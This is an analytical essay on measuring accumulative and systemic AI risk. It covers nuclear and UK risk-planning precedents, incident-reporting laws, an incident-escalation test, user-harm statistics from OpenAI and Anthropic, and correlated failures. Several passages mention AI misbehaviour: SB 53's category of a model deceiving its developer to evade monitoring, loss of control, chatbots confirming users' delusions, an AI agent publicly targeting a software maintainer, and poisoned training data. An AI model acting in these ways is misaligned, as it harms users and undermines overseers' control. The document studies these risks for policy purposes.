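In the 1950s and 1960s, US nuclear regulators built their licensing system around a single scenario. The Atomic Energy Commission asked applicants to describe the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident experts thought could really happen, and to show that people outside the site would receive no more than a set dose of radiation. For water-cooled reactors, this came to mean a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Engineers designed emergency pumps and containment buildings to cope with this break, and generally assumed that a plant that could survive it could survive smaller ones too.

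The Reactor Safety Study (1975), usually called WASH-1400, gave reasons to doubt this. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, examined two reactors and listed events that could start an accident. For each event, the team drew a tree that branched wherever a safety system might work or fail. It then estimated the probability of every branch and added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core. The total was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

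| Diameter of the break | Estimated frequency per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 |
| ½ inch to 2 inches | 10 in 10,000 |

In the pressurized-water reactor, small pipe breaks contributed several times as much to the probability of a core melt as large ones did. In the boiling-water reactor, pipe breaks of any size contributed less than disturbances in normal operation that the safety systems then failed to control.

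A small leak differs from a large one in more than size. When a big pipe breaks, the pressure collapses within seconds and automatic systems flood the core. With a small leak, the pressure can stay high for hours, the plant needs different pumps, and operators have to work out what is going wrong.

A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the Lewis group approved of the general method. It also complained that regulators and researchers had paid too little attention to the study's findings on small breaks, disturbances and human error.

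About two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where operators noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the Three Mile Island crew.

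No large pipe had broken. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the focus on large breaks had left people poorly prepared for slower accidents that depended on human judgement. Licensing rules had also let applicants analyse equipment failures one at a time rather than in combination. WASH-1400 had estimated one break in the smallest class every 1,000 reactor-years. By 1979 American power reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, so the expected number of such breaks was about 0.4, and a leak of this size was not very surprising.

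Planning for the large-break scenario had still helped. The containment building was designed for that scenario, but it also kept most of the radioactive material inside during this accident, which nobody had planned for. The neighbours received very small doses.

For AI, the precedent shows that preparing for the worst case doesn't automatically cover the lesser ones. WASH-1400 itself consisted of scenarios, so the precedent doesn't count against using them, but the team used a great many and added them up. They could do this because they had plant diagrams and decades of records on how often valves and pumps fail. AI assessors have no such diagram of a society, and their records are much thinner. WASH-1400 also studied one reactor at a time, so it offers little evidence about failures in many places at once.

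### Reasonable worst cases in British risk planning

The British government long used a similar method for national emergencies. For each risk in its National Security Risk Assessment, officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they considered plausible, and scored its likelihood and impact. The choice of scenario could matter a great deal. In the 2017 public register, officials expected an influenza pandemic to be very severe, but put the deaths from a new infectious disease at up to 100. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

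In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The Academy criticised the reliance on a single scenario, which hides how uncertain a risk is and how many forms it could take. Some of those forms are milder and more likely, and need different preparations. The Academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk and looking more closely at the connections between risks.

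The government accepted part of this. For its 2023 register, it looked five years ahead instead of two for non-malicious risks, drew on more outside experts, and used more than one scenario for some risks. It also moved chronic risks, which do their damage gradually, into a separate process. Even so, in 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 was still calling for a move away from single worst cases. The separate process gives gradual AI harms a place in national planning, but planners could more easily overlook how those harms might worsen an emergency on the main list.

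### Harm without an event

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that AI assessors similarly underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this *trajectory neglect*. In their example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and breaks no rule. Over many conversations, the chatbot may keep confirming the same view until the user finds it hard to consider alternatives.

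Li and colleagues give several reasons why assessors miss such harms. A gradual loss of confidence leaves no record comparable to a dangerous answer, which assessors can copy and inspect. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since loneliness may lead someone to use a chatbot, using the chatbot may make them lonelier, or both. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

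Li and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from social media. One study they cite found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it, an effect that checking posts one at a time would miss. Another found that social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others, and little change in the rest. They hypothesize that chatbots might have stronger effects, because they can answer a user's latest objection, remember personal details and advise the same person on work, relationships and shopping.

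The direct evidence on chatbots is mixed. In one three-week study, talking to a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. A four-week randomised trial found no significant effect from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more reported worse outcomes, but the trial couldn't show that the extra use was the cause.

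Li and colleagues are right that a test of single replies can't establish that months of use are safe. They also claim that assessors underestimate the harm, but supporting this would require an estimate of how large the harm is, which they don't offer. They recognise that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so they propose asking for more evidence about a permanent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task.

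### Survival stories and the size of a decision

In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and ask what could. They find four possibilities: technical limits keep AI from becoming powerful enough, society bans the dangerous research, the goals of powerful AI turn out to be harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

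In a reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objects that one successful safeguard may not be enough. Less powerful AI, used throughout the economy and government, could slowly weaken connected institutions until an ordinary shock brought them down. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes this type of risk as "accumulative". Technical limits on the most powerful systems would not prevent it. In the same example, suppose the gradual route has a 5% chance of ending in disaster even when at least one of the four safeguards succeeds. The total risk is then 6.25% + 93.75% × 5%, or about 11%.

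Gradual weakening also makes accidents less useful as warnings. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than calm reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees when the threat is a sudden catastrophe, but points out that a weakening system may keep absorbing shocks until it reaches a tipping point. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so their shrinking reserves didn't cause the failures that might have led to stricter rules.

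The precautionary principle says roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. According to the reply, it also shares a weakness with de minimis thresholds, because the result depends on how decisions are grouped. The principle will usually allow a single new AI system, which may bring large benefits, but may call for caution about all such systems together. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to settle the matter and is pessimistic about the outcome, given the slow response to climate change.

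Setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among developers in advance would remove the ambiguity. This would require someone with authority over all the developers, and the EU's Code sets no such limit. Vredenburgh's argument that AI is weakening institutions rests on a comparison with banks, so it is a reason to measure institutions' resilience, not evidence that they have already lost it.

### How much of the tail single scenarios cover

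The most obvious advantage of assessing one scenario at a time is that outsiders can check the result. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". A reviewer of one combined figure for AI risk would have to check hundreds of such judgements at once. Single-scenario ratings can also change as evidence comes in. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

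Tests can stop being informative, though. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in the August report, Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

A scenario also makes it clear who should act. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon can add filters or delay the release. But no single company can fix AI-assisted fraud across a whole country, and when everyone shares responsibility for the problem, it may go unaddressed.

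The best argument for assessing one scenario at a time is that unrelated small losses rarely add up to a large one in the same year. Suppose 1,000 unrelated stressors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. On average, ten of them cause losses each year, and the chance that 30 or more do is about one in five million. A single catastrophe with a 0.1% chance per year of costing $30 million is nearly 5,000 times as likely to cause a loss that large. Someone who cares only about losses of $30 million or more could study the catastrophe and ignore the stressors.

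This depends on the stressors being unrelated. Suppose that in one year out of 100 a new attack tool raises every stressor's chance of causing a loss from about 1% to 5%, and that the chance is slightly lower in other years, which keeps the long-run average at ten losses a year. In the bad year, 30 or more losses are almost certain. The annual chance of losing at least $30 million from small stressors alone is then about 1%, or ten times the chance from the catastrophe.

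Clusters of small harms would be one sign that single scenarios miss much of the tail risk. Japan's breach reports clustered in October. Independent incidents occurring at a steady rate would almost never produce such a sharp jump, though shared suppliers and duplicate reports may explain part of it.

Investigations of major failures would provide more direct evidence. If they showed that hospitals or payment networks broke down mainly through combinations of minor faults, and that the AI models involved had all passed their developers' tests, the current list of scenarios would be leaving out a large part of the risk. The developers' approach would look much better if small harms multiplied for years while institutions kept working, and the worst losses came from threats already on the list.

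## Finding and counting small harms

Before combining small AI harms into an estimate of systemic risk, an assessor needs an inventory that lists the sources of harm and estimates how much harm each one does. Mistakes in the inventory carry through to the final estimate, because no later calculation can correct for a harm that was left out or counted twice.

### What each entry needs

The invented entry below covers medical advice from chatbots.

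| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of harm | One person who delays treatment and becomes sicker as a result |
| Exposed population | 2 million people a year who ask a chatbot about symptoms |
| Rate | 0.1%, or 2,000 people |
| Baseline without AI | 0.08%, or 1,600 people, who would have delayed after using a search engine or asking a friend |
| Harms that AI prevents | 500 people who would have delayed, but saw a doctor because a chatbot told them to |

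In this example, chatbots cause 900 delays a year and prevent 500, so the total rises by 400, from 1,600 to 2,000. An assessor who subtracts the 500 again from that increase gets −100 and wrongly concludes that chatbots reduce delays. But an assessor who starts from reports of chatbots' mistakes needs to subtract the prevented delays, because those reports cover only the 900 that chatbots cause.

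The right figure depends on the question. The 400 shows whether chatbots make things worse overall, while a court awarding compensation would look at the 900. Hospitals have to plan for all 2,000, since the patients need treatment whoever misled them. An assessor comparing harm with coping capacity should therefore include the baseline.

Choosing what to count is difficult because an AI system's outputs are the easiest to count but the furthest from harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates three levels at which researchers can evaluate a system: what it produces, how people use it, and how it affects society. A test can show that a chatbot often makes false claims, but whether those claims mislead anyone depends on who reads them and in what setting. Whether they damage public knowledge depends on things like the strength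 of fact-checking institutions.

The baseline is usually the least reliable number in an entry, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. Comparisons of users with non-users have the cause-and-effect problem that Li and colleagues describe, and randomised trials are rarely large enough to detect a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

### One event in several registers

Suppose hackers steal customer records from an online shop and use them, with cloned voices, to defraud 200 customers of $1,000 each. The shop compensates the customers in full, pays $100,000 for an investigation and loses $300,000 in sales. Three organisations record the damage:

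| Record | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Police fraud statistics | Money taken from customers | $200,000 |
| The shop's report of the breach | Compensation, investigation and lost sales | $600,000 |
| A study of trust in online shopping | Lost sales | $300,000 |

The records add up to $1.1 million, but the damage is at most $600,000 because the records count two losses twice. Compensation only moved the customers' loss to the shop, and the lost sales appear in two of the records. If the customers bought the same goods elsewhere, the shop's lost sales are not a loss to the country, and the total falls to $300,000.

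Real rules can produce the same overlap. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures in finance, requires firms to report major incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how a firm calculates its losses. The firm adds up stolen funds for which it is liable, compensation, lost revenue and several other costs, and doesn't deduct money it recovers. This is a reasonable way to judge how serious an incident is for one firm, but if a bank recovers its costs from a software supplier and the supplier also reports them, a regulator who adds up the two reports will count the same money twice. The regulation also leaves in place the separate duty to report personal data breaches, so the same intrusion can appear in two registers.

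An assessor can avoid most double counting by giving each event one identifier and recording each loss once, under whoever finally bears it. The assessor then needs a separate entry for lost trust only to cover effects that the other entries leave out, such as people who were never victims but stop paying online.

### What reporting laws count

Incident reports are an obvious source for an inventory, but the main AI laws collect reports of severe events. California's law on advanced AI, *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

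- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm

The law defines catastrophic risk much as OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for a single incident, so separate frauds again don't count. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with aggregated information, but only about incidents that individually meet the definition.

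The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. A single death or a case of serious harm to someone's health can be a "serious incident" under Article 3(49), as can serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (European Commission, 2025), explains that the reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 has a separate duty for the most advanced general-purpose models. As of September 2025, the Article 73 duty was due to apply from August 2026, according to *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), a notice accompanying the draft. But neither duty requires a company to add up minor harms, so there may be no serious incident to report if a chatbot gives a million people slightly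 worse advice.

DORA requires financial firms to add up small incidents. Every month, firms must check for recurring incidents and treat them as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. An incident is usually major if it affected critical services and crossed at least two thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in costs.

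Suppose a faulty AI fraud filter blocks payments at a large bank four times in five months. Each failure affects a different 30,000 clients and costs the bank €40,000. No single failure crosses either threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €160,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident.

*Article 4 Recurring incidents* (European Commission, 2024), part of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690*, applies a similar rule to cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks. So the usual objection, that grouping small incidents is impractical, is weak for a single company. The bigger limitation is that each company looks only at its own incidents. If the same fraud filter fails once at each of 40 banks, none of them has a recurring incident. Grouping by root cause also leaves out harms that have different causes but strain the same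 institution.

### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on real cases. They drew on AI law and on practice in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. *Causation.* Did AI contribute to the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
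2. *Scope.* Does existing law exclude the case, for example because it is military?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even if no harm has followed yet.
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
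5. *Harm.* Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. *Spread.* Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. *Irreversibility.* Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

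| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of people made sexualised images with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
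| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
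| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear role for AI, such as the espionage. The assessors could escalate the Grok images and the cases of psychological harm only because the pattern criterion let them group similar incidents. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole set 4 to 5.

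That rating was partly a matter of judgement. When the team applied the scale's written, quantified descriptions, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining them. A stricter assessor could have applied the same eight criteria and issued only an alert. Entry 968 in a public incident database also complicates the count because it contributes to both of the Russian cases.

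Gomez and colleagues trace the difficulties to a chain of dependencies. A trigger for reporting needs a definition of the harm, and someone has to hold the data that show whether the definition is met. They identify four weaknesses in current laws:

- Most triggers wait for confirmed harm, even where early warning matters most. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.
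- Assessors consider incidents individually.
- Some thresholds are hard to use. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has breached a law on fundamental rights. SB 53's numbers are clear, but they exclude a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.
- The laws look for events, and some harms have no event.

The test can't show how often the laws miss serious incidents, because the team chose the ten cases, applied its own procedure to them, and had no independent answers to check the results against. The point about cumulative harm doesn't depend on the test, though, because anyone can check it against the wording of SB 53.

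### Harms with no starting date

Gomez and colleagues call the harms in the last group *standing conditions*, meaning continuing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no single incident to report. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the slow loss of reliable public information. An event-based rule handles these badly because it triggers reports constantly if the existence of the harm is enough to require one, and never if it isn't.

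The best data on standing conditions come from AI companies' analyses of their own users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three problems. The right-hand column applies those rates to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* says OpenAI's chief executive had recently given.

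| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three numbers add up to 2.96 million, but some people show more than one sign, and OpenAI did not publish the overlap. The number of different people is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all. (Gomez and colleagues wrongly describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.)

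A figure like 560,000 is a count of signals, and it takes several steps to get from there to the number of people ChatGPT has harmed. One step is to correct for detection errors. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, the same share that OpenAI's detector did. About 240,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 80,000 real cases.

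Estimating harm from the 0.07% figure also requires a baseline, because some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and some of them use ChatGPT. The figure doesn't show whether their symptoms began before they used ChatGPT, or whether using it made the symptoms better or worse. OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If so, the update could have prevented a great deal of harm without changing the 0.07%, because that percentage describes users' messages, not ChatGPT's responses.

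A weekly rate alone is also not enough to work out how many people show signs over a year. If the same 560,000 people show signs every week, the annual total is 560,000, but if they are different people each week, it is about 29 million.

The number is still useful despite these problems, as long as it is labeled correctly. Even a small change in how ChatGPT treats such users could affect thousands of people. If a change made things worse for 1% of the 560,000, it would affect 5,600 people, though OpenAI's data give no basis for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 10%.

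### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring what an AI system does to its users. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. They call these effects *disempowerment*.

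A small AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. For example, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot could be rated "severe" for distorted beliefs. To protect privacy, the researchers worked with summaries of groups of conversations and did not read users' chats without permission.

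The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. But the rate could be much higher for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

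Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had led to actual harm. They found evidence of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions that users regretted in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because most people who regret an action won't return to the same conversation to say so.

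The rates could also be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still confuse "moderate" with "severe", which matters a lot when severe cases are so rare. Some users may also have held the false belief before they used Claude. Without a comparison group, even these conversations don't show how many people would have been better off without Claude.

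The study also reports that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The rise could reflect changes in Claude, in its users, in what they were willing to disclose, or in who gave ratings, and the researchers can't separate these explanations.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be combined directly. OpenAI's main rates are shares of users in a week, while Anthropic's are shares of conversations, and one person may have dozens. The categories also differ, since someone can become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false.

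### Setting a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which a regulator responds to an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. They take the idea from finance, where payment firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed it by a set amount. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

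Under the proposal, AI companies and regulators first agree on categories of harm, so that different companies count the same things. The companies then measure these harms continuously instead of publishing a single snapshot. Finally, regulators decide how much harm to tolerate.

Suppose a company checks a random sample of a million conversations every week and normally finds 1,000 with a certain problem. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count about 32 above or below 1,000. An alarm set at 1,100 would go off falsely only about once in 1,000 weeks, but a lasting rise to 1,200 would almost certainly trigger it in the first week.

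A tolerance can fail in less obvious ways. If the company compares each month only with the previous one, the rate can grow by 2% a month without triggering an alarm, and be 27% higher after a year. If the rate is stable but the number of users doubles, the number of people affected also doubles without triggering an alarm. A regulator could deal with both problems by also setting a fixed limit on the total number of cases, ideally linked to how many people the relevant services can help. A change in the detection method can also look like a change in harm, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones.

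Using tolerances also means accepting whatever harm exists when monitoring begins. That suits a regulator who wants early warning, but estimating the total risk also requires an estimate of the harm below the alarm level.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Where companies don't publish such data, combining reports from the public may reveal a harm that no single report could establish. Many reporting systems are not designed for this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that systems that focus on resolving individual complaints seem to have had little effect beyond those complaints.

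Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for detecting whether a system harms some groups more than others. It works as follows:

1. Choose a system and a harm, and list the groups to check, such as women under 30.
2. Find each group's share of everyone who uses the system or is subject to it. This is the reference population.
3. Choose how far a group must be over-represented among the reports to cause concern. The researchers call this factor β. If a group makes up 10% of the reference population and β is 1.5, the test looks for a share of reports above 15%.
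4. Update the evidence for every group after each report.
5. Flag a group as soon as its evidence passes a threshold, which is higher when there are more groups to check.
6. Allow for differences in how readily groups report, to estimate how much more often the flagged group suffers the harm.

One version of the fourth step works like a series of bets. For the group in the example, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. The money is multiplied by 1.85 when a report comes from the group and by 0.85 when it doesn't. If the group's true share of reports is 15%, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, and the gambler has at most a one-in-290 chance of ever reaching $290. If the true share is 30%, the gambler typically reaches $290 after about 80 reports. If there are 29 groups and each is flagged when its gambler reaches $290, the chance of wrongly flagging any of them is at most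 29 in 290, or 10%. An administrator can therefore check the results after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm above 10%.

The sixth step needs an assumption about how readily people report harm. A group can be over-represented in reports because its members suffer more harm or because they report it more readily, and these two factors multiply. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given amount of harm, then its rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

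Dai and colleagues applied the method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. Because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, the exercise shows how quickly the method can confirm a suspicion but not whether it would have identified myocarditis without one.

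Another trial used simulated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage. Only refusals of applicants with healthy finances counted as the harm. With β at 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of about 400 to 640 complaints, and that group's true risk was 65% to 70% above average. A faster, approximate test did worse when β was 1.6 and applicants with weak finances complained most. The first group it flagged had a true risk only 5% above average.

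The method finds unequal harm, so it would miss a chatbot that harmed every group at the same rate. It also needs a reference population, which for a hiring tool would be everyone the tool had screened. The employer or the software company has that list, but an outside investigator usually doesn't.

People also have to recognise that something has gone wrong before they can complain about it. In the sample of rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those with signs that a distorted belief had taken hold. Complaints are therefore likely to understate this kind of harm, perhaps most when the conversation has changed someone's mind.

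### What the public databases count

Two public collections try to record AI incidents of every kind. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database, mainly from news reports, and it includes both alleged and confirmed harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

The highest entry number in Gomez and colleagues' sample from the AI Incident Database is 1375, which gives a rough idea of the database's size in early 2026. Japan's privacy regulator received more reports than that in the four and a half months to mid-October. The database's entries also vary greatly in what they represent. The Grok images (number 1329), psychological harm from chatbots (number 1253) and the exposed Moltbook database each have one entry, so a chart of entries per year would give all three the same weight.

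Dependence on the news creates further bias. News outlets are less likely to report a country's thousandth voice-cloning fraud than its first, so coverage may fall as the harm grows. Coverage can also rise as the harm shrinks. Suppose incidents fall from 10,000 to 8,000 in a year, while growing public interest raises the share reported from 1% to 2%. The database would gain 160 entries, up from 100 the year before, and AI would appear to be getting more dangerous. Harms in countries with few journalists, or in languages that the editors and software handle poorly, are also less likely to be recorded.

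Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues like these from their method and use reports of individual experiences with a specific system. An assessor can still use the catalogues to find kinds of harm that belong in the inventory, but needs other sources for the rates. For many harms, only the AI companies hold the data needed to calculate rates. Gomez and colleagues point out that these companies also have the least incentive to report what they find.

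## Harms that share a cause

An inventory gives a rate for each stressor but doesn't show how often several occur together. A common cause can make a very bad year hundreds of thousands of times more likely without changing the average.

### One average, two tails

Suppose that 100 stressors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a serious episode. The expected number of episodes is 100 × 1% = 1 a year, whether or not the stressors are related, because expected values add.

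The spread around the average does depend on the links between them. Take n yes-or-no events that each have probability p, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the events are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the total (the average squared distance from the expected number) is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For unrelated events, the variance is np(1 − p). The last factor multiplies this and grows with n, so a correlation that looks trivial between two events can account for most of the variance across a hundred.

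If the 100 stressors are independent, the chance of ten or more episodes in a year is about 7.6 in 100 million. If instead one year in 20 is a bad year, in which each stressor's chance of an episode rises to 15%, the chance in the other years has to fall to 0.263% to keep the long-run average at 1% (0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.263% = 1%). In a bad year the expected number of episodes is 15, and the chance of ten or more is about 94%. In the other years it is practically zero. Overall, the annual chance of ten or more is about 4.7%.

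| | Independent stressors | One bad year in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per year | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Chance of a year with no episodes | 37% | 73% |
| Chance of ten or more episodes | 0.0000076% | 4.7% |

This change comes from a correlation of only about 0.10 between any two stressors. Both occur in the same year with probability 0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.00263², or 0.113%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The difference, divided by p(1 − p), is 0.104. An analyst who compared stressors two at a time could easily dismiss a correlation this small.

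The record of past years can be misleading too, because quiet years become more common. About 60% of ten-year periods contain no bad year. An assessor with data from such a decade would estimate about 0.26 episodes a year instead of 1 and find no correlation. AI agents have been in wide use for much less than ten years.

The *effective number* of independent stressors, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), also expresses this effect. Here it is about nine, so the total fluctuates as much, relative to its average, as the total of nine independent stressors would. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more stressors of the same kind eventually barely reduces this relative fluctuation.

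*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the effect of a shared cause in dollars. In its model, a firm needs $2,245 of capital to cover the losses of one AI agent in 99% of cases. With 256 independent agents, it needs $153 per agent, because few go wrong at once. If all 256 run on the same base model, it needs $782 per agent.

### Common causes in nuclear engineering

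Nuclear plants have backup pumps in case the main one fails. If each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000 when operators need it, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a flood can disable both pumps, and so can a maintenance worker who makes the same mistake on each.

In the 1970s engineers developed the *beta-factor model* to account for this. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every similar component at once, and that the rest are independent. With β at 5%, a common cause disables both pumps with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 50 times more likely to fail than in the simple calculation, and a third pump of the same type would barely help.

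Some designers of AI systems still treat errors as independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make AI more reliable by running the same task several times and comparing the answers. It assumes that if one run errs with probability p, two runs err together with probability p², because each run uses different random settings. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, its remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between runs, which partly supports the assumption. But no number of repeated runs removes the average error, and that error also correlated between different models, at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

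*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three AI agents that vote on an answer. If every failure of the best agent has a shared cause, the three together cannot be more reliable than that agent alone. The paper varies the shared fraction to test its effect, but doesn't measure it.

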